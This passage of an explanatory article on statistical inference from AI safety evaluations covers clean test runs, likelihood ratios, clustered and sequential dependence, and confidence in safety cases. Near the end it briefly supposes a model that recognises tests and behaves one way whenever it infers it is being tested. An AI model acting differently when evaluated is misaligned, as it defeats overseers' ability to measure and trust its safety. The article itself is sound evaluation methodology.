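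The second figure is so high because the rival hypothesis puts most of its probability on high failure rates, which are easy to rule out. Half of its probability is on models that help with more than half of all dangerous requests, and a few dozen refusals would have ruled those out. Only 1 part in 10,000 is on failure rates below 1 in 10,000. A more reasonable doubter might think a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 about as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If the rival hypothesis gives equal probability to each tenfold range of failure rates from one in a million to certainty, the 520 refusals raise the probability of "never fails" to 66 percent.

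A developer who picks the rival hypothesis after seeing the result can therefore report any figure from 51 to 99.8 percent. The honest choice is the hypothesis people are worried about, which for serious harms is usually that the system fails, but rarely.

### The most that a clean result can say

In a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, Kaur works out how this limit constrains test design. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so the figures are easy to check.

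Kaur compares a failure rate p with a safer rate half as large, because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With the safer hypothesis on top, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

For small p this ratio is roughly e^(np/2). No other result from a test of the same size favours the safer hypothesis as much, so this is the most support the test can give. Kaur calls it the *evidential ceiling* and points out that rescoring or regrouping the results afterwards cannot raise it.

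Even the longest feasible run of passes provides little evidence of safety when failures are rare. Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials, and that a useful result must at least double the odds of the safer hypothesis. A run with no failures then meets this standard only if p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. If the result must multiply the odds by 100, p must be above about 9 in 100,000. For rarer failures, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

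Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is below this boundary, since nobody has good measurements of such rates. The boundary also depends on the assumed size of the test, and ten million trials would lower it a hundredfold. The developer would then need ten million dangerous requests different enough to count as independent, and a reliable way of judging the answers, which are probably bigger obstacles than computing power. Methods that make rare failures more frequent in the test can also test for rates below the boundary with fewer trials.

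### When one failure favours the safer hypothesis

Kaur also compares a clean result with a result of exactly one failure. For 520 trials, the likelihood ratios in favour of the safer hypothesis are:

| Rival rate | Safer rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 percent | 0.25 percent | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.05 percent | 1.30 | 0.65 |
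| 0.01 percent | 0.005 percent | 1.03 | 0.51 |

At a rival rate of 0.133 percent, or about 1 in 750, a clean result multiplies the odds of the safer hypothesis by 1.41 and a single failure divides them by 1.41, so the two are equally strong evidence. At lower rival rates, the failure is stronger evidence. In the bottom row, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly halves them. The rate at which the two are equally strong falls as the number of trials grows, and is about 7 in a million for 100,000 trials.

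In the top two rows, a result with one failure supports the safer hypothesis because one failure is closer to what that hypothesis predicts. At a failure rate of 1 percent, 520 trials should produce about five failures, and at 0.5 percent they should produce two or three. Exactly one failure has a probability of 2.8 percent at the higher rate and 19 percent at the lower, so this result favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.8. That support comes from the 519 passes. The failure itself still counts against the model, because a pass in its place would have doubled the ratio to 13.7.

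This makes one of Kaur's headline findings less striking than it sounds. Kaur says that above the crossing rate a clean result outweighs a single failure, and gives 1 percent as an example. But at 1 percent both results favour the safer hypothesis, so they don't conflict. They favour different hypotheses, with the clean result as the stronger evidence, only when the rival rate is between 0.133 and about 0.267 percent.

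### How much support is enough

Whether a ratio of 1.3 or 13.7 is enough depends, as before, on the starting odds and the cost of a mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is the better choice on average if

P(rival | result) × L < P(claim | result)

that is, if the odds of the claim after the test are greater than L. The likelihood ratio therefore has to exceed L divided by the starting odds.

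Suppose that L is again 100, and that the developer is deciding whether the failure rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. A developer who starts from even odds needs 915 passes without a failure to reach the required ratio of 100. Someone who already thought the lower rate nine times as probable needs a ratio of about 11, or 478 passes. A sceptic who thought it nine times less probable needs a ratio of 900, or 1,351 passes. Disagreement about the starting odds changes the size of the test less than one might expect, because the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the required ratio.

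The failure rate matters much more. With even odds and the same cost ratio, Kaur finds that the developer needs 9,204 passes if the rival rate is 0.1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. Both figures keep L at 100, which isn't always right. If each failure does the same harm, a model that fails a hundredth as often does a hundredth of the harm over the same number of uses, so an L of 100 at a rate of 1 percent would fall to about 1 at 0.01 percent. Even odds would then justify release with hardly any testing. The large sample sizes are appropriate when the rarer failures are also much worse, for example if one could help somebody start an epidemic.

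### Testing for an absent capability

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a way to test the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, at a stated error rate. The tester sets a threshold rate, runs independent trials, and counts those in which the model shows the capability. The tester may conclude that the true rate is below the threshold only if so low a count would have been improbable had the true rate equaled the threshold.

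To conclude that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 percent, with a 5 percent error rate, a tester needs 299 trials if none produces a harmful answer, as before. The tester needs 473 trials if there is one harmful answer and 628 if there are two. After one harmful answer in 520 requests, the tester can therefore still conclude that the rate is below 1 percent, but two would be too many.

A small test may also fail to support a claim that is true. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, one-tenth of the threshold, has only a 74 percent chance of passing all 299 trials. The *power* of a test is its chance of supporting the claim when the claim is true. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too little power for the thresholds their accompanying policy claims implied.

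The calculations above assume that testers fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester instead stops after 299 trials if there are no failures, but after one failure continues to 473, hoping to see no more. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 percent now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to 7.6 percent. Further extensions would raise it again.

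Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt a method that allows for this, the *sequential probability ratio test*. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it reaches either an upper limit, which favours the claim, or a lower limit, which favours the rival. If the claimed rate is 0.1 percent, the rival rate is 1 percent and the chance of error in each direction is 5 percent, the limits are about 19 and 1/19. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 1.009 and each failure divides it by 10, so the tester can stop after 326 passes in a row, while a second early failure would end the test in favour of the rival. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs 628 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their procedure takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

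Testing for many capabilities at once raises the chance of at least one false report of absence. If a model has ten capabilities at exactly the threshold rate, and each test has a 5 percent chance of missing its capability, that chance is about 40 percent. One correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1 percent, each one then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. This correction is for developers who report on each capability separately. A developer who claims only that *all ten* are below the threshold, and withdraws the whole claim if any test fails, doesn't need it, because they can make a false claim only if the test for a capability that is present misses it.

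### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

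No test of ordinary length can show that software meets such a requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be only one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear in a test of one copy, or 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies at once. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the system is this reliable would take about three times as long, with no failures.

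Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testing can be short if a system rarely receives inputs in use but a tester can run them quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. They doubt that this would help much in practice, because systems that rarely receive inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody also has to decide whether each answer is correct.

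Language models are closer to this exception than flight software is, because a tester can send thousands of requests at once instead of waiting for users. It takes about 3 million passes to show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, which may be feasible for a developer with an automated judge. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes 3 billion passes. A service handling a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day at that rate.

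Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. In their model, an observer who knows nothing in advance about a program's failure rate, and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Similarly, if every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, 520 refusals in a row give about a 50 percent chance that the next 520 requests will all be refused, and a 0.05 percent chance that the next million will be.

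An observer who starts with a favourable opinion can reach a stronger conclusion, but the test adds little to that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer can test a program for only 1,000 hours but wants at least a 50 percent chance that it will run for a million hours without failing. To reach 50 percent after a test with no failures, the observer must have put the chance at about 46 percent before the test.

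Developers usually fix a system's faults as they appear. They tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total time on test was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. Similarly, a developer who retrains a model after a harmful answer cannot simply add the earlier refusals to the later ones, because they came from a different model.

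### What prior evidence can add

If testing cannot supply enough evidence, the rest has to come from what the developer knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle and examine how much each possible source of that knowledge could contribute.

If a developer's method of building systems has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last four models all proved safe, this is 5/6, which leaves a one in six chance that the next model is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the new model is like the old ones in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no measure of similarity that could justify that assumption for software.

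Mathematical proof seems more promising, since it can cover cases that nobody has tested. But proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Running several separately written programs and letting them vote would help greatly if they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini expect that combining all these sources with a clean test would improve confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

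About twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that no one can ever support a claim of failure below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They say they set no such number because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. They also put more weight on the *probability of perfection*, the probability that a program has no faults. Good engineering practice aims to remove faults altogether, so they regard it as evidence of perfection rather than of some particular low failure rate.

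The observer who thought every failure rate equally plausible gave no weight to a rate of exactly zero. If that observer had instead begun with a 50 percent belief in perfection, 520 refusals would raise the belief to 99.8 percent, and the chance of a million more refusals would be 99.8 percent instead of 0.05 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from the starting belief, so the developer has to be able to defend it. A developer might be able to do that for a nuclear protection system, which Littlewood and Strigini say can in principle consist of a few lines of code. Defending the belief is much harder for a language model, which picks its words partly at random and which its developers cannot inspect line by line.

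By 2011, faster and cheaper computers had also made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers can be trusted. For example, if there is a 1 percent chance that the automated judge is broken and marks every answer as a refusal, then even a very unsafe model has at least a 1 percent chance of a clean result. The likelihood ratio in favour of "never fails" therefore cannot exceed 100, whether the developer runs 520 trials or 5 million.

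## What dependence does to the inference

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent once the failure rate is fixed, but a developer who doesn't know the rate can still learn from each outcome. The model in the earlier example is equally likely to be one that never complies with dangerous requests or one that complies with 10 percent of them. It has a 95 percent chance of refusing the first request. After ten refusals, its chance of refusing the next one is 97.4 percent, and it rises only because the refusals make a failure rate of zero more likely.

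### Exchangeability

This reasoning is justified if an observer judges the outcomes to be what the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti called *exchangeable*, meaning that any record of passes and failures is exactly as probable as the same record in another order, so only the number of failures matters. De Finetti proved that if this holds for a sequence that could continue indefinitely, the observer's probabilities match those of someone who believes that trials fail independently at a fixed rate but is unsure what it is. A developer therefore only has to judge whether shuffling the outcomes among the trials would destroy any information, and doesn't have to decide whether a language model really has a failure rate in the way that a coin has a bias.

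The sequence must be able to continue indefinitely. Suppose a tester knows that exactly one of 520 prompts gets a harmful answer, and goes through them in random order. The outcomes are exchangeable, but each refusal makes a failure on the next prompt more probable, and after 519 refusals a failure is certain. In independent trials at a fixed rate, earlier refusals would not change the probability of a failure.

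The sequence also has to include the uses the claim covers. If the developer would not treat the test requests as interchangeable with next month's user requests, de Finetti's theorem supports conclusions only about further test requests.

### Trials in clusters

Suppose the 520 prompts came from 52 templates, each worded ten ways. Ten failures in one template would suggest a weakness to that template, while ten failures in ten different templates would suggest a general weakness. Shuffling the outcomes across the prompts would erase this difference, so the 520 outcomes are not exchangeable. The ten wordings of one template may still be exchangeable, and so may the 52 templates.

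Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. In n independent trials, the variance of the observed failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. If the trials come in clusters of m, and outcomes within a cluster have an intra-cluster correlation of ρ, each outcome also varies together with m − 1 others. This multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur applies this correction to red-team benchmarks and finds that modest clustering greatly reduces the effective sample size. With clusters of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29 percent of n.

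For 52 templates with ten tests each, a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of 274. Kaur warns that using 274 as n in (1 − p)ⁿ gives only a rough approximation, because the design effect corrects a variance, whereas the evidence in a clean result depends on the probability of seeing no failures.

The sounder method is the *beta-binomial model*. It gives each template its own failure rate and draws these rates from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The two parameters of the distribution, a and b, follow from the average failure rate and the correlation:

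a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The probability that all m prompts from one template pass is then

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

Each factor is larger than the one before because every pass is evidence that the template has a low failure rate. With an average failure rate of 1 percent and a ρ of 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. All ten prompts in a template then pass with probability 0.932, compared with 0.904 for ten independent prompts. The chance of no failures across all 52 templates is 0.932^52, or about 2.6 percent.

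| ρ | Effective sample size | Chance that a model failing 1 percent of the time gets a clean result | Likelihood ratio for "never fails" against 1 percent | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.5 percent | 186 | 0.57 percent |
| 0.1 | 274 | 2.6 percent | 39 | 0.82 percent |
| 0.5 | 95 | 22 percent | 4.6 | 2.0 percent |
| 1 | 52 | 59 percent | 1.7 | 5.6 percent |

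The last three columns use the beta-binomial model. Putting the effective sample size into (1 − p)ⁿ instead would give a 6.4 percent chance of a clean result at a ρ of 0.1, and 39 percent at 0.5. In this example, that shortcut correctly shows that dependence weakens the evidence but overstates by how much.

The beta distribution is an assumption, and other models with the same average failure rate (1 percent) and the same ρ (0.1) give different chances of a clean result. If about 9 percent of templates fail 11 percent of the time and the rest never fail, the chance is 3.4 percent. If all ten prompts share a single outcome in one template out of ten, and the prompts in the other templates are independent, the chance is 0.9 percent. A developer who reports one adjusted figure should say which statistical model produced it.

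A clean result gives no information about ρ. Testers estimate ρ by comparing how much outcomes vary within templates and between them, and 520 identical outcomes don't vary at all. Under Kaur's proposed reporting template, developers give either an estimate of ρ from the run or an upper limit on it. After a clean result they can give only a limit, so they have to argue for one or use a value measured on systems that did fail.

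Few developers publish the information a reader would need for this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which developers report evaluations of frontier models, and none describes how the trials depend on one another. The model card for Claude 2 comes closest, with an incidental remark that about half of the sampled responses went wrong in one of the four flagged cases. If every response had about a 1 percent chance of failing, two or three failures among five responses to one prompt would be very unlikely, so the remark is evidence that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

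The design effect also shows that adding unrelated templates increases the effective sample size more than rewording existing ones. With 52 templates, the effective sample size can never exceed 52/ρ, however many wordings the developer writes. At a ρ of 0.5, that limit is 104 trials. One prompt from each of 520 unrelated templates would give an effective sample size of 520, five times that limit.

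### Trials in sequence

Some trials depend on one another because of their order. A control system may receive a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault, or a self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row after road conditions suddenly change. A failure may also corrupt a program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. An AI agent that keeps notes from one task to the next could fail several tasks in a row for the same reason.

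The statistician Jerome Klotz described the simplest model of this kind in 1973. The *Klotz model* has two parameters, the overall failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and if it is smaller, passes and failures tend to alternate.

The overall failure rate has to stay the same from one trial to the next, and this fixes the probability that a pass is followed by a failure at (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). A clean result needs one pass at the start and then n − 1 passes that each follow a pass, so its probability is

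(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has only a 0.7 percent chance of a clean result in 5,000 trials if the trials are independent. If λ is 0.9, the chance is about 61 percent. The system still fails five times in 5,000 trials on average, but the failures come in bursts of about ten. A test therefore contains half a burst on average, and most tests contain none. If λ is 1, every trial repeats the first outcome, so the chance of a clean result is 99.9 percent for a test of any length.

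Alternation makes almost no difference, because failures at this rate are rarely consecutive anyway. With λ at 0, so that one failure never immediately follows another, the chance of a clean result is still 0.7 percent.

### The lowest confidence that fits what the assessor knows

An assessor rarely knows λ, and may think that the trials are probably independent without being sure. *Conservative Bayesian inference* can account for this doubt. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test, and few assessors can justify one. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior distribution that fits them, updates each on the test result, and reports the lowest resulting confidence in the claim.

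*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. The claim is that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Before testing, the assessor is 75 percent confident that the developers met a stricter target of 1 in 100,000. The assessor also thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the tests are positively dependent, meaning that λ is greater than p.

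To find the lowest confidence after n passes, put each part of the assessor's belief where it does the claim least good:

- The 75 percent goes on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst rate that meets the target. A clean result then has probability (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.
- The 5 percent goes on a rate just above 1 in 10,000 with λ equal to 1. A clean result then has probability 0.9999, however long the test.
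- The remaining 20 percent goes on a rate just above 1 in 10,000 with independent tests. A clean result then has probability (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

Bayes' rule gives the confidence in the claim as the first contribution divided by the sum of all three. It starts at 75 percent and rises to about 90 percent after 35,000 passes, as the passes rule out the third possibility. It then falls, returning to 75 percent after about 160,000 passes and reaching 43 percent after 300,000. If the assessor had been certain that the tests were independent, the confidence would have been over 99.9 percent by then.

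Confidence falls because a system that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about three times by then, while perfectly dependent tests could keep passing indefinitely. Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary ways this could happen. The test cases may all be easy, or the method of judging outcomes may miss failures.

The same fall in confidence occurs when assessors have complete distributions over failure rates instead of putting all 75 percent on a single rate, although an assessor who also believed in lower rates would be less surprised by a long run of passes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows this with an example that uses the same bound of 1 in 10,000, which was the target for a secondary safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Three assessors have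 the same average estimate of the failure rate but are 60, 63 and 83 percent confident in the bound, and each puts 5 percent on positive dependence and 5 percent on negative dependence. As passes accumulate, confidence rises, peaks and then sinks towards zero for all three. Salako and Zhao prove that this must happen whenever such an assessor gives positive dependence any probability.

How soon confidence starts to fall depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. Under the formula, the second assessor's confidence peaks at about 83 percent after 22,000 passes, then falls to 65 percent after 100,000 and 17 percent after a million. The third assessor, who initially put much more weight on extremely low failure rates, is still about 91 percent confident after a million passes. So in any test that a developer is likely to run, the practical effect can be to limit how high confidence rises rather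 than to make it collapse.

Confidence doesn't collapse at all if the system might be perfect. In a second nuclear example, an assessor is 70 percent confident that a simple protection system contains no faults whatever. No number of passes counts against perfection, so confidence in the bound keeps rising, but only to a limit of

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9999 × φ)

where φ is the probability of positive dependence. With a φ of 5 percent the limit is 93 percent. With a φ of 30 percent or more, the conservative confidence stays at 70 percent throughout, so the assessor gains nothing by testing. To get further, the assessor needs evidence of another kind, such as a check that the test cases were hard enough and that the judge can recognise a failure.

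The same method can be applied to the 520 refusals. Suppose the developer is 75 percent confident that the model fails at most once in 1,000 requests, and wants to claim a failure rate below 1 percent. If the trials are certain to be independent, 520 passes support the claim with at least 99.7 percent confidence. If there is a 5 percent chance that the trials are positively dependent, that minimum falls to 90 percent. After 5,200 passes, with the same chance of dependence, it would be 8 percent, because a model that fails once in 1,000 requests should have failed about five times by then.

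### When a few failures reassure

Salako and Zhao distinguish self-driving cars from the protection system because the cars' software relies on machine learning to do a complex job, and nobody can expect it to be free of faults. The same is surely true of a language model. In their example, the claim is that a fleet causes a fatal accident less than once in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. The developers' target is a hundred times stricter, and the assessor assumes that no car can do better than one fatal accident in 10¹⁵ miles.

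If the fleet drives without a fatal accident, doubts about independence eventually undermine confidence, as they did for the shutdown system. Salako and Zhao report that confidence can instead grow towards certainty if a few accidents are followed by a very long run without any. The accidents are evidence that the tests can fail. Perfectly dependent trials either all pass or all fail, so one failure among many passes rules out perfect dependence.

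In the shutdown system example, an assessor with the three-part belief described above was 43 percent confident after 300,000 passes. If one isolated demand had failed and the others had passed, that would have ruled out perfect dependence, and confidence would be above 99.9 percent. But a single failure doesn't rule out values of λ just below 1, and a conservative assessor has to allow for those too. This is why the fleet in the vehicle example must drive much further to reach the same confidence after each extra accident, and further still if the accidents are consecutive.

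If the accidents were few and isolated, and the assessor believed in positive dependence at least as strongly as they believed that the developers met their target, the conservative confidence is zero and no amount of driving can raise it. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to check for this before testing begins and, if they find it, to look for stronger evidence first.

AI developers can get much of the reassurance that a failure would give by running the test on a positive control, a system known to have the fault. If the test detects the fault there, that shows the test does not pass every system, but it could still miss the fault in a different model.

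### When assuming independence does little harm

Salako and Zhao find that early in a test, confidence is often nearly the same with or without the assumption of independence, so they don't conclude that assessors should always give it up. Doubts about negative dependence, where successes and failures tend to alternate, hardly ever matter after a test with no failures, because the longer a system goes without failing, the less its outcomes look like they alternate.

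Assuming independence is also fairly safe if the system might be free of faults and the doubt about independence is small. In Salako and Zhao's figures for 100,000 passes, an assessor who assumes independence for such a system can be 99 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3.7 in 100,000, and a slight doubt raises that bound only slightly. If the system can't be free of faults, and the developers' target was 1 in 100,000, the corresponding bound is 4.7 in 100,000. In that case a doubt of 0.35 percent, which an assessor could easily round down to zero, raises the bound to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher.

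The Klotz model assumes that each outcome depends only on the one before it and that the kind of dependence never changes, so it can't describe a system that its developers update halfway through the test or that fails more at certain times of year. It also doesn't fit prompts that a tester sends all at once, because their order means nothing. The beta-binomial model is the natural choice for those. Salako and Zhao recommend the Klotz model as the simplest one that includes independence as a special case. An assessor who doubts it can repeat the analysis with a more general model.

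### Lines of evidence that share an assumption

Developers usually support a safety claim with several kinds of evidence, such as a benchmark, a red-team exercise and an analysis of how the system works. If each of these three results favours the claim by a factor of 10, multiplying them to get a factor of 1,000 is valid only if the results are independent both given the claim and given its rival. Otherwise, the likelihood ratio for each later result must be conditional on the earlier results.

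Suppose a developer runs two separate test suites and has the same automated judge score both, again with a 1 percent chance that the judge is broken. If the judge works, an unsafe model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a clean result on each suite. One clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 91. Two clean results have a combined ratio of only 100, because a broken judge passes the model on both suites, so the second suite adds almost nothing. If the second suite had its own judge, which broke independently of the first, multiplying the two ratios would be correct and would give about 8,300.

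A model that recognises tests could have the same effect as a broken judge. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that policy. Together, the results then can't provide more information about the model's safety than the policy itself does, however many kinds of test the developer adds.

The usual advice is therefore to vary the evidence, but the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have shown that this advice has exceptions. In their model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth, and an unreliable one gives a favourable report with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. If two favourable reports come from one instrument, both are uninformative if it is unreliable, but their agreement also makes it more likely that the instrument is reliable. Sometimes the second effect is stronger. For example,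 if each instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives favourable reports 20 percent of the time, two favourable reports have a likelihood ratio of 7.3 when they come from the same instrument and 5.1 when they come from separate instruments.

This exception is unlikely to help a developer with a clean result. In the model, one instrument can beat two only if an unreliable instrument gives favourable reports less than half the time, but a bad safety test misses faults and so passes nearly everything. If an unreliable test gives a clean result 90 percent of the time, two clean results have a ratio of 1.3 if they come from the same test and 1.6 if they come from separate tests. Separate tests therefore give more support, though neither pair gives much.

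### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call an argument *two-legged* if it supports one claim in two different ways, for example by testing a program and proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Bev Littlewood and David Wright examined such arguments in 2007. Salako and Zhao cite this work as one of their sources for the finding that favourable evidence can lower confidence.

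A shared weakness can have this effect even if each leg supports the claim by itself. Suppose that the specification may be wrong, and that the engineers use it both to judge the tests and to write the proof:

| Possibility | Probability at the start | Chance of passing the test | Chance that the proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | 80 percent | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| The system is unsafe and the specification is right | 15 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
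| The system is unsafe and the specification is too weak to show it | 5 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Passing the test raises the probability that the system is safe from 80 to 92 percent. A successful proof alone raises it to 87 percent. The two together raise it only to 88 percent, so an assessor who already knows the test result should become less confident on learning that the proof succeeded. After the test, it is improbable that the system is unsafe and the specification sound, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about the specification. Proofs are hard to complete even for safe systems, but easy if the specification is too weak, so in this situation a successful proof is mild evidence of a weak specification.

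The figures are invented, and a proof that usually succeeded for safe systems would weaken the support less. The engineers could avoid the problem by having somebody else check the specification, which is a better use of effort than adding a third leg that relies on the same specification.

### Dependence between the claims in a safety case

Dependence weakens an argument when any one of several lines of evidence would be enough to support the claim, because dependent lines are more likely to fail together. If a claim fails only when two lines of evidence are both wrong, and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the claim fails is 0.25 percent if the two are independent and 5 percent if they always go wrong together. Many safety cases instead require every supporting claim to be true. The main claim is then more likely to hold if the supporting claims tend to be wrong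 together than if they tend to be wrong separately.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates confidence in part of the cyber misuse case mentioned earlier, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and shut the system down within one more. The paper gives these steps illustrative probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent, and adds four assumptions that link the evidence and the steps to the claim.

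It then combines the seven components in two ways. The *product method* multiplies their probabilities, as if the components were independent, and gives about 20 percent. The *sum of doubts* adds up the probabilities that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1. Here the total is more than 1, so the method gives a confidence of zero. By either method, each component would need a probability of about 99.3 percent to reach 95 percent overall. These seven components are only a fragment of a full safety case.

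The paper lists independence among the assumptions of both methods, but only the product method needs it. The chance that at least one component is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the components depend on each other. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts that sum from 100 percent, so it gives a safe lower limit on the chance that all the components are true. For seven components at 95 percent each, that limit is 65 percent, and the product method gives 70 percent. If the seven were always true or false together, the chance that all are true would be 95 percent.

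The true figure probably lies somewhere in between, because the steps share causes. The same team, budget and research may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, and the decision to shut down depends on what the monitoring finds. The paper suggests Bayesian networks as one way to represent this dependence. These are diagrams that show how each claim depends on others, with a probability for each link. They need many more numbers than the simple methods do, and according to the paper, developers probably can't justify even the few numbers that the simple methods need.

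Neither simple method raises confidence when two lines of evidence support the same claim. Under both, every claim a developer adds lowers the result, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. The paper proposes letting two lines of evidence for the same claim raise confidence together, provided the developer argues that they rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. That argument needs its own evidence, because two tests can look different and still share a judge, a specification or a source of prompts.

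## Measured dependence in benchmarks, judges and programs

A correction for dependence is only as accurate as the value of ρ it uses. If the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten wordings each, a ρ of 0.04 gives an effective sample size of 382, and a ρ of 0.74 gives 68. Researchers have found values this far apart on two benchmarks. Most of the measurements come from tests of what models can do or how well they grade answers, and only one of the studies of test items used attacks on models.

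### Questions that share a source

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) began this work for language models by adopting *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences. The ordinary standard error depends only on how much each question's score differs from the average. The clustered version also multiplies these differences for each pair of questions in the same cluster and adds the products. If a model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

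Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks, both with and without adjusting for dependence between related questions. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the adjusted standard error to the unadjusted one.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
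| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

When a test finds no failures, clustered standard errors don't help, because they are zero, just like ordinary ones. They are also unreliable in small tests that do find failures. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. In small tests with clustered questions, both ordinary and clustered intervals contained the true score less often than their stated confidence level. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models instead.

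Dependence between questions varies with what they share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants generated from each template. For one small mathematics model, ρ within templates was about 0.74. Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the ten-template tests, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

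Qiu found much weaker dependence in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Within repositories, ρ was typically about 0.04, and controlling for task difficulty reduced it to about 0.01. Forty tasks from two repositories gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random. The weaker dependence makes sense because two bugs in one repository may have little in common, whereas two variants of a mathematics template need the same method.

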